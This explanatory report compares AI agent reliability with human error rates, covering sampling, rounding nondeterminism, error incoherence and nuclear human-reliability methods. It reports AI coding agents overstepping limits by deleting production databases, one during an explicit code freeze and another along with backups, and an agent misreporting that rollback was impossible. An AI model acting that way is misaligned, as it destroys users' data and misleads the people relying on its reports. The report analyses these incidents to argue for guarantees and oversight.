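# The reliability of AI systems compared with human error, and what to guarantee before they act at scale

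## What does it mean for a person or an AI system to be reliable?

In everyday speech, a reliable person is someone who mostly gets things right and whose occasional mistakes are ones that colleagues expect and can repair. Engineers define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a machine does its job without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Both meanings now matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies have begun to give AI systems work that people used to do, such as writing code, answering customers and issuing refunds. People make mistakes in these jobs too. If an AI system makes about as many, whether it is fit to take over depends on what kinds of mistakes it makes and how much work it does.

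### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a service where an AI agent writes software from users' plain-English descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the live system. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the standing directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still ran commands that wiped the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies, and traced the commands to database queries that had returned no results.

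When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent's reply was that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable", Fortune (2025) reported. He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

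Masad confirmed the deletion, but most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, and the accounts differ in places. SaaStr links eleven warnings in capital letters to the code freeze. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a report by the news site The Register, puts the remark about capitals next to a different complaint, about a database of 4,000 fictional people.

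Was the agent unreliable? That depends on which of four things one is asking.

**How often does it fail?** This case is a single failure, but similar losses followed. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* describes one that a user of Google's Gemini command-line tool suffered days later, and in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Such failures recur, but we can't calculate their rate because none of these reports includes the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

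Reliability depends partly on whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each get 60 tasks in 100 right. One always fails the same 40, so its owner can learn which they are and give them to people. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its chance of getting any given task right five times running is about 8%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study that cites the Replit case, gives the example of an airline agent that approves an identical refund request on three attempts and denies it on two. Nobody reran Lemkin's Replit session from the same starting point, so we can't tell whether the agent would have failed the same way each time. He did write on 20 July that it had broken a freeze again within seconds, which looks more like a persistent defect than bad luck.

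The deletion was partly foreseeable. According to TechTarget's timeline, Lemkin was complaining of fake data and fake reports the day before, and Replit at that time used a single database for preview, testing and production. An experienced engineer could have predicted that a bad change would eventually reach live data. It would have been much harder to predict that the agent would run that particular command at that moment, against that instruction. The agent's output also showed no sign of doubt when it was wrong about the rollback. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the claim.

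The first deletion did less damage than it first appeared to, because the rollback worked. The PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database in a single nine-second call to the company's cloud provider, and the founder said that customers lost reservations and new signups (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The two deletions were similar acts. The difference in damage came largely from what the surrounding systems had kept, which depended on backups and permissions as much as on the AI.

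### From a prompt to an action

The part of such an agent that chooses what to do is a language model. This is a learned system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data (here, a very large body of text) and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Its input, the prompt, arrives as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A small piece of ordinary software then draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the sequence, and the model computes a fresh distribution for the token after that. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

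$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" assigns a probability of 0.95 to "Canberra" and 0.03 to "Sydney" (both figures are invented), with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Most draws from these probabilities give the right answer and a few do not, even though the model and the prompt are the same each time. If the model draws "Sydney", that word also affects the rest of the answer, because the model computes each later token from all the text so far.

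A chatbot only produces text, while an agent also takes actions through tools, over several steps. When the model's output includes a command in an agreed format, a surrounding program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task ends or somebody stops it.

This explains how the system in the Replit case could be given a plain instruction and do the opposite. The code freeze and the empty query results both reached the model as text in a prompt. Such text, even a warning in capitals, can make a forbidden command very unlikely but cannot rule it out. Lemkin himself concluded that on Replit "there is no way to enforce a code freeze". With a database permission, software outside the model blocks the command whatever the model outputs. After the incident, Replit added a barrier of this kind by restricting the agent to a development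 database by default.

The same mechanism is a reason to discount the agent's apology. When asked why it had deleted the data, the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking". It generated that sentence token by token, like the rest of its output, as a likely continuation of a question about a blunder, so the sentence is weak evidence of why it deleted the data.

### Error rate, exposure, severity and guarantee

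An *error rate* is the number of failures of a stated kind per attempt, or per unit such as a mile or an hour. The kind must be stated because an agent's rate of deleting databases and its rate of misnaming folders may differ by a factor of many thousands. *Exposure* is the number of actions, miles or hours over which failures can occur. *Severity* is how much harm a failure does, whether measured in money, lost hours or injuries.

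The classical engineering definition of *reliability* requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known distribution of the demands that the system will meet, and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents currently lack all three. An agent may reach a correct result by an unsafe route, so that observers disagree about whether it failed. It may meet any web page or any instruction in ordinary language, and the software, data and users around it keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use the word for consistency, robustness and predictability, which they can measure today. Consistency is how reliably a system produces the same outcome when someone repeats a task under the same conditions, robustness is how well it keeps performing when wording or tools change in ways that should not matter, and predictability is how well one can tell beforehand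 which tasks it will fail. Twelve metrics cover these three dimensions and safety. Reliability in this sense is separate from average success, so a system that succeeds less often can still be more reliable than one that succeeds more often.

A *guarantee* is a justified upper limit on the probability or severity of failure, together with the conditions under which the limit holds. Aviation certification, for example, aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. This target specifies the kind of failure, the limit and the unit of exposure, and the standards behind it also require explicit operating conditions. "Our agent is 99% accurate" gives a number without specifying a kind of failure, an upper limit, a unit of exposure or operating conditions.

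Three of these quantities combine into one formula:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times \bar{s}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions, $p$ the probability that an action fails, and $\bar{s}$ the average severity of a failure. Rabanser and colleagues build their safety score on the same product of probability and severity, which they take from a 1981 paper on risk by Kaplan and Garrick.

Suppose a clerk makes 100 changes a day to a company's records and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, at an average cost of $500 per error. The expected harm is $50 a day. An AI agent with the same error rate and cost per error that makes 10,000 changes a day has an expected harm of $5,000 a day. Bringing that back to $50 would require cutting the error rate to 1 in 100,000, the average cost to $5, or some combination of the two.

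The formula gives an average, so 1,000 losses of $100 and a single loss of $100,000 produce the same result, although only the second might close the company. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. Otherwise, a system that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would score well. Averaging is also a problem when an agent's actions carry different risks. If an agent performs 9,990 harmless look-ups and 10 deletions in a day, one error rate for all 10,000 actions is a poor measure of the danger, and it is better to apply the formula to each type of action and add up the results.

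If a person must approve each action before it takes effect, $p$ becomes the probability that the agent errs *and* the person misses the error, but $N$ can grow only as fast as someone can read. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has settings that make it ask permission before particular actions, but some programmers let it decide more on its own, partly to save time.

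### The argument for a guarantee

The case for asking more of AI systems than of people runs like this:

1. People make mistakes, so a demand for no errors at all would disqualify human workers along with the machines.
2. The mistakes of AI systems are harder to foresee than those of people.
3. An AI system takes far more actions than a person in the same time, and more still when many copies of it run at once.
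4. An AI system with a human-level error rate per action can therefore do much more harm than a person, including harm for which nobody has prepared. Matching the human rate is not enough.
5. So before anyone gives such a system powers to act at scale, someone must supply a guarantee.

Premise 3 works through $N$, as in the example of the clerk. Premise 2 has no symbol in the formula, so it works indirectly. Organisations put checks where people tend to make mistakes, such as a second signature on large payments or a prompt before a deletion. Errors elsewhere go unchecked, so more of them get through and they do more damage before anyone notices. Because of premise 1, the conclusion can require only a ceiling on failure, not perfection. The step from 4 to 5 also assumes, though the list doesn't state it, that setting a limit beforehand is better than watching the system and correcting it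 along the way. People who make this assumption have in mind events like a deletion that takes nine seconds.

One of the three main replies is that *parity with people is enough*. If an agent makes no more errors per task than the employee it replaces, each piece of work is as safe as before. The agent does more harm in total only because it does more work, and the benefits grow in the same proportion. Supporters of this view add that society already accepts the human error rate for this work, so it would be odd to reject the same rate because the output is larger.

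Another reply is that *only total harm matters*. On this view, predicting failures is useful only if it lowers the total, so a system that fails rarely enough is acceptable however strange its failures are. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider a similar view, that people might tolerate an agent that is right 99% of the time even if the remaining 1% is completely unpredictable. They disagree when an agent acts alone and the stakes are high, because they think accuracy would then have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictability stopped mattering. Over 100,000 actions, 99% accuracy means 1,000 failures, 99.9% means 100, and 99.999% means one.

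The last reply is that a guarantee would be desirable but is unattainable. A limit on the probability of failure requires a definition of failure and a known range of conditions, and an agent that works on the open internet has neither. On this view, insisting on a guarantee would either forbid useful systems indefinitely or encourage paperwork that certifies nothing. Rabanser and colleagues describe the same obstacles but draw a milder conclusion. They point out that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects, well before it had formal models, and they expect measurement and formal definitions for agents to develop together.

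## Why does an AI system give different answers to the same question?

People who ask a chatbot the same question twice often get different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because operators have the software around the model pick each token by a random draw. Answers can still differ when operators turn the draw off, and an agent may act differently because a web page or database has changed since its last run. Operators can remove some of these causes if they accept slower computing, but others would remain unless everything the agent interacts with stayed the same.

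### Sampling and temperature

A language model first computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variation in AI agents, works through an example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps. It treats each step as a single token to keep the arithmetic simple.

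| Next step | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At temperature 1, an agent with these scores would deny about 190 out of 10,000 identical requests. At temperature 0.5 it would deny fewer than ten, and at temperature 2 nearly 800. The 190 customers would be no different from the rest. An operator can also drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Keeping only the three most probable steps would rule out the denial here, but the model's scores, not the operator, determine which steps are dropped.

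The software draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the next number. Running the same model with the same seed, prompt and settings should therefore produce the same answer.

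At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so most software takes the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, but Hydari and Iqbal note that the text can become repetitive.

### Rounding

A model often gives different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero, because of how computers add numbers.

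Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and rounds to the nearest. If it adds 1230 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1234 to 1230, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240.

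Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. If the two small numbers are added first, the result is about 1.008. If 1.0 is added earlier, rounding removes each small number and the result is exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same sum.

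A large model performs billions of additions for every token, and changing their order slightly shifts the scores it gives to possible next tokens. This usually doesn't change the output, because the leading token is well ahead, but it can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a pair of runs in which this happened. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. From that word on, the two runs were continuing different texts, and the differences could grow.

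Rounding therefore matters most when no option is much more probable than the others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly in four models, on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. In all four, the shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. They note that these shifts also affect the odds when the temperature is above zero, although the ordinary random draw then hides them.

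### Batches on a busy server

Rounding makes the order of additions matter, but it doesn't explain why the order changes. A common explanation is that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, has many cores working at once, and the order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, attributing the order to how parallel threads are scheduled.

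*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of the AI laboratory Thinking Machines (September 2025), quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. A test program in the article multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. The results are identical to the last bit, even though the cores work in parallel. According to Thinking Machines, none of the sums a language model computes to produce its next token needs to depend on which core finishes first.

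The order of addition changes with other people's traffic. A server processes requests from many users in batches to make better use of the chip. With a large batch, each core can handle whole sums. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can change with the number of other people online, even though none of their text is used to produce it.

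Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the text that followed differed.

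The laboratory then replaced the routines that do the sums with *batch-invariant* ones, which add in the same order however many requests arrive together. With this change, all 1,000 answers were the same, which is good evidence for the explanation. The new software was slower, though its developers had not yet put much effort into optimising it. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 with a first deterministic version, and 42 after an improvement to one component, which is about 60% longer than with the standard software.

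A study by Yuan and colleagues gives a better idea of how often rounding makes an answer wrong than the eighty wordings of a biography do. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) with greedy decoding on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model on each set under 12 hardware configurations, using every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

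The largest effect was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.33 points, so a typical swing in BF16 was nearly three problems. The standard deviation stayed below 2 points for the two non-reasoning models. Small differences can grow more over a long chain of working, and in reasoning models the two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

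On MATH500, a longer test, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by about one point in BF16, even though over 90% of its answers diverged in wording. In FP32, 2.2% of answers diverged. Much of the variation that users notice therefore leaves the overall score almost unchanged, although gains on some problems may offset losses on others.

Running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and computes in 32, which used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. They tested only small models, so the effect on accuracy in the largest commercial systems is uncertain.

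### Changing context and tools

Two runs of an agent can differ even with perfect arithmetic, because the user's request is only part of what reaches the model. Hydari and Iqbal list other inputs, including the conversation so far, retrieved documents, stored memory, the tools available at that moment and whatever those tools return. They point out that setting a seed doesn't stop a web page or database row from changing. The program around the model also adds variation, for instance when a tool times out and the program tries again or takes a fallback route.

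The agent's loop then amplifies small differences. Suppose in one run the support agent looks up an order and finds that the delivery was recorded as damaged. In another run, one different token leads the agent to pass the case to a human before looking up the order. The later prompts in each run contain different facts, so the two runs may end in different decisions about the same refund.

Replaying an agent's run therefore requires the seed, the exact prompts, the model version, and either recordings of what every tool returned or a copy of the systems behind the tools. A faithful rerun of the Replit session, for example, would have required the production database as it stood before the deletion.

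Some of this variation is desirable. If a parcel has arrived since a customer first asked for a refund, the same request should get a different reply. Inconsistency counts against an agent only when the relevant facts were the same, which can be hard to establish in a live system.

### Repeatable but wrong

With greedy decoding and batch-invariant routines, a model always gives the answer it scores highest, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4. With sampling at temperature 1, it answers correctly four times in ten. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant routines, every copy answers "Sydney" every time. If the two probabilities were swapped, every copy would answer correctly every time.

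When an error is repeatable, engineers can look for its cause and check whether a repair works, which is difficult with a fault that appears once in 500 runs. But a deterministic system is guaranteed to repeat an error only if the input is exactly the same. If a user asks for "Australia's capital" instead of "the capital of Australia", the model computes new scores and may give a different answer. Since users seldom type identical words, a deterministic system could still seem erratic to them.

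### How much of the error is random?

If most failures are random, trying again will often help. If most are systematic, it won't. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the balance. Their motive was a question about more powerful AI, namely whether it will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, like a person who is a "hot mess". They start from a standard result in statistics:

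$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between a system's average outcome and the right one, and variance is the spread of its outcomes around that average. They define *incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A value of 0 means the system fails the same way every time, and 1 means its failures cancel out on average.

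A program either passes a software test (1) or fails it (0). Let $p$ be the share of runs in which an agent's code passes a given test, so the error is $1 - p$. The average outcome $p$ is $1 - p$ below the target of 1, so the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$. The variance is $p(1-p)$, which is a fraction $p$ of the error.

The two agents from the start of this report each get 60 tasks in 100 right, but their incoherence differs. The agent that always fails the same 40 tasks has an error of 0.4, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. The agent with a 60% chance on every task also has an error of 0.4, but this consists of 0.16 squared bias and 0.24 variance, so its incoherence is 0.6. Incoherence here is the chance that a randomly chosen failed test would pass if the agent ran it again.

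In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the repair. They also asked the models about matters such as self-preservation.

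Each question received at least 30 answers. For the two multiple-choice sets, ten different groups of worked examples were placed before the question, and the model ran three times with each group. The variance on these sets therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as random sampling, so it covers more than inconsistency under identical conditions.

The study's firmest finding is that, on every task and with every model, failures were more incoherent when the model had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half was clearly more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate. Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, raised accuracy and slightly lowered incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

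Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy MMLU questions a smaller share of those errors was random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a simple algorithm that moves a point step by step towards the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that their aim towards the bottom improved faster than the steadiness of their movement.

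With o4-mini and 320 answers to each GPQA question, averaging answers reduced variance, the random part of the error, in inverse proportion to the number averaged, as theory predicts. Bias did not change. Voting among samples uses the same principle. It works less well for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database, because an agent can't repeat the action and average the results.

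### Disputes over the study

The study drew strong criticism online, much of it about its incoherence ratio. A model could cut both its squared bias and its variance a thousandfold and have the same incoherence, so the ratio doesn't measure how often a system fails or how much harm it does. A broken model that gives one wrong answer to everything would have an incoherence of 0. Under the formula for software tests, a test that an agent fails in one run out of 100 has an incoherence of 0.99, while a test that it fails in 99 runs out of 100 has an incoherence of 0.01.

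Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed about the broken model but replied that the measure is meant to describe what failures look like, separately from how common they are. He argued that if a powerful system did pursue a goal outside its training, high variance would be better, because different copies would pursue different goals and each copy's goal would change over time. He made an exception for bad goals that developers train into a system by mistake.

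The critics are right that the incoherence ratio doesn't show whether an agent is safe to use. If an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 sessions, the expected harm is the same whether or not it would repeat the mistake on a second run. The ratio is still useful for choosing a remedy. A high value suggests that repeated attempts or averaging could help, and a low one suggests that somebody has to find and fix a defect.

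Some critics also thought the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency was obvious, because models reason for longer on harder questions, where everyone makes more mistakes. But more mistakes need not mean more random ones. For example, an agent that always fails a very hard test has an incoherence of 0. The comparison within single questions also holds the question's difficulty fixed. One critic answered that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, simply because of how the question works. The experiment can't rule this out, so the correlation stands but doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency.

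Critics also complained that the paper overemphasised the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings where the study compared them. This is limited support, because one was the experiment with small networks and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by impression. His more modest conclusion, that greater capability does not consistently make errors more systematic, fits the data better. He conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post had been sloppy, and the team revised the post. In the current version of the paper, the team uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" and describes the effect of size as dependent on the experiment.

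All this evidence comes from models of summer 2025, and the random share of errors may be different in newer ones. It supports the claim that a substantial part of the error in those models was random, and that the random share was larger on long tasks, which are the ones companies want agents to do.

### Is a learned system "non-logical"?

People sometimes say that AI systems give different answers to the same question because they are non-logical. The word is accurate if it means that no explicit rule about the subject produces the answer. In conventional refund software, by contrast, a programmer writes a rule such as "refuse if the order is more than 30 days old". Anyone can read that rule, compare it with company policy and work out what the program will do.

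In the example from Hydari and Iqbal, the model calculates the score of −1.0 for denying a request by combining a list of numbers that represents the conversation with a list of learned numbers for that option. Training adjusts the learned numbers so that likely continuations score highly. The arithmetic follows exact rules, but none of them is about refunds, and no line of code specifies when the agent will refuse.

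Training can produce a close imitation of rule-following, as it did in the small networks that learned to copy an algorithm, but the imitation can fail in cases where the rule would work. In 2024 researchers showed that language models changed their answers when irrelevant details in a question changed. A system applying the correct rule would have ignored those details. Models have become much more capable since then, but researchers were still studying the problem in 2026. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark for sensitivity to the wording of prompts.

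Such a system can still produce valid reasoning. A language model can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a formal language in which a conventional program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The program accepts the proof if the steps are valid, even if the model found them by association and might have produced a different proof, or none, on another run.

The manuscripts are limited evidence of reliability. OpenAI says that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. A machine-checked proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, so a mathematician still has to confirm that it matches the intended theorem. Calculating a success rate from the finished manuscripts would also require the number of failed attempts.

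"Non-logical" therefore describes how a learned system arrives at its output, not how good that output can be. But because nobody can determine what the system will do by reading its rules, as they could with the refund software, someone has to check its output or measure how often it fails. In mathematics, a checker can verify a result exactly before anyone relies on it. Most refund decisions and database commands have no comparable test of whether they are the right thing to do.

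## How often do people err, and do AI systems err in the same way?

An AI system's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people fail at the same work, and few employers have measured this. The most thorough attempts come from nuclear power, where regulators want to know how likely an operator is to skip a step or turn the wrong valve during an accident.

### Putting a probability on human error

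Engineers call the method human reliability analysis. Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, began it in the 1950s by studying human error in aircraft weapons systems, according to Kelly and Boring's 2009 training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*. Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia later developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which became the most widely used version, and published it as a handbook.

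An analyst using THERP has operators walk through a procedure, breaks it into steps and lists the errors that are likely at each one. An error of omission leaves something out, while an error of commission does something wrong, such as choosing the wrong switch. For each error the analyst looks up a nominal probability, meaning a best estimate for ordinary conditions, and then multiplies it for anything that makes the work harder. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion guide to the handbook, use these nominal values:

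| Error | Nominal probability |
|---|---|
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 |
| Choosing the wrong switch from a clearly marked group | 0.001 |
| Misreading a meter with a needle | 0.003 |
| Choosing the wrong switch among similar ones that differ only in their labels | 0.003 |
| Misreading a chart recorder | 0.006 |
| Misreading a graph | 0.01 |
| Leaving out a step of a long written procedure that has no boxes to tick | 0.01 |

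The values apply to qualified staff with at least six months in the job, working in adequate light and under no unusual stress. Each value has an error factor, usually 3, and is divided and multiplied by that factor to give a range. For an omission with a nominal probability of 0.01, the range is about 0.003 to 0.03.

Kelly and Boring put average human performance between 1 error in 1,000 attempts and 1 in 100. They describe rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as exceptionally good, and 1 in 10 or worse as poor. They note that people in regulation are tempted to push the estimates lower, but consider this unrealistic.

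One of the examples that Bell and Swain work through is short enough to follow here. A reactor has a small leak of coolant. An operator must leave the control room, check a valve in a stairwell, set more valves in the pump rooms below, and then close off another area one level further down. A colleague in the control room must first remember to send him. That makes four things somebody could forget, each with a nominal probability of 0.01. The chance that at least one goes wrong is

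$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.039$$

or about 4%. But this is an emergency, so the operators are under moderately high stress. For experienced staff following a step-by-step procedure, THERP doubles the probabilities for stress. (It multiplies them by five for tasks such as continuous monitoring.) At 0.02 per omission, the chance of at least one error rises to about 8%. The operator outside the control room also has to wear protective clothing, which is hot and uncomfortable and makes him want to finish quickly. His three probabilities therefore double again, to 0.04:

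$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.96^3 \approx 0.133$$

The chance of an error is now about 13%, more than three times the starting figure. Bell and Swain concede that some analysts might find the second doubling too pessimistic.

SPAR-H, a simpler NRC method derived from THERP, starts from an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, then adjusts it for time pressure and other conditions. Barely adequate time multiplies the probability by ten, and ample time can divide it by a hundred. In an example from Kelly and Boring, the probability that a crew fails to restore a plant's service water rises from 0.001 to 0.1 when the crew has just enough time, is under high stress and faces a complex task.

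The calculation for the coolant leak leaves out the chance that a colleague notices the error. If a second person independently overlooks 1 error in 100, an omission with a probability of 0.01 gets past both people once in 10,000 attempts. But people in the same room are seldom independent, because they hear the same conversation and may share the same wrong idea. For two people whose errors are highly dependent, Bell and Swain use a probability of about 0.5 that the second fails when the first has failed. The omission then gets past both about once in 200 attempts, so adding the second person halves the failures, whereas an independent second person would reduce them a hundredfold.

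All these figures also depend on what counts as one attempt. At an error rate of 0.01 per step, a ten-step task has about a 10% chance of containing an error. A comparison between a person and an AI agent therefore needs to use the same unit for both, rather than a human error rate per step and an agent's success rate per task.

### How weak the data are

Bell and Swain acknowledge that recorded data on human error are scarce. Most of the handbook's estimates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and the ranges around them are expert judgements, not statistical confidence limits. Most of the estimates are for actions that follow a rule, and Bell and Swain had relatively little information on errors in interpreting a situation or deciding what to do.

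The NRC has since tried to collect better data. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report for the NRC by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, gathers results from plant records, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments. Some of the counts are reasonably large. In German nuclear plants, for example, staff carrying out familiar sequences of tasks skipped steps 3 times in 3,067.

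There is very little data on rare tasks. German staff forgot a step in 1 of 48 attempts without stress and in 2 of 41 under moderately high stress. The second rate is a little over twice the first, but with only three errors in total, this is weak support for THERP's doubling. Staff may also have corrected some errors before anyone reported them, which would make the true rates higher.

Another weak point is multiplying the separate effects of several difficulties to estimate their combined effect. Xing and colleagues reviewed a limited set of experiments and found that adding the effects usually fitted better, although they caution that no single rule may cover every combination.

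Two experiments differ on whether the effects of two sources of error add or multiply. In a study of drivers, the error rate was 12% for experienced drivers in simple conditions, 21% for inexperienced drivers in simple conditions and 25% for experienced drivers in complex conditions. If the effects of inexperience and complexity add, inexperienced drivers in complex conditions should have an error rate of 34%, and if they multiply, 44%. The measured rate was 32%, which favours addition. In the other experiment, 120 students solving geometric puzzles had an error rate of 1.2% on simple puzzles without time pressure, 4.6% on simple puzzles with it and 8.3% on complex puzzles without it. For complex puzzles under time pressure, addition predicts about 12% and multiplication about 32%. The measured rate was 37.5%, which is closer to the prediction from multiplication.

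In the coolant example, adding the effects of stress and clothing instead of multiplying them changes the total only slightly, from 13% to about 11%. The difference would be much greater with larger multipliers.

According to Bell and Swain, analysts mostly estimate whether a worker will carry out each instruction correctly, and only occasionally consider acts that no instruction called for. They also leave out sabotage and assume that staff believe they are acting in the plant's interest. This may be reasonable for licensed operators following a procedure, but an analysis confined to the assigned steps could have missed the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database on Replit, which nobody had called for. A low human error rate from such an analysis doesn't cover everything a worker might do wrong, and an AI agent's rate of failing its assigned task also leaves out harm from acts outside that task.

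### Slips, lapses and mistakes

A total error rate mixes failures that have different causes. The psychologist James Reason sorted them by what the person was trying to do, in a scheme that Kelly and Boring teach to analysts. In a slip, someone has the right aim and understands the situation but does the wrong thing. In a lapse, they fail to do something they intended to do. In a mistake, they do what they intended but have misunderstood the situation. Reason treats deliberate rule-breaking, which can include well-meant shortcuts, as a separate category called a violation.

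Suppose a clerk handles refunds. Typing $500 instead of $50 is a slip, and forgetting to record the payment is a lapse. Believing that customers have 60 days to return goods when the limit is 30 is a mistake, and she may repeat it all week without noticing. Skipping an identity check to clear a long queue is a violation. Better screens and checklists help with slips and lapses, but a clerk who has the return period wrong needs someone to tell her the correct one.

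Human error rates also vary with the type of task. Xing and colleagues looked for the lowest error rates that people achieve when nothing makes the task unusually hard. These were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for noticing information and for carrying out actions, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for understanding a situation, and about 1 in 100 for making decisions. Only a few results support the figure for decisions, chiefly from operators training on simulators. Still, people appear to be much less reliable at making judgements than at pressing the right button, and many of the jobs that companies now give to AI agents involve judgement.

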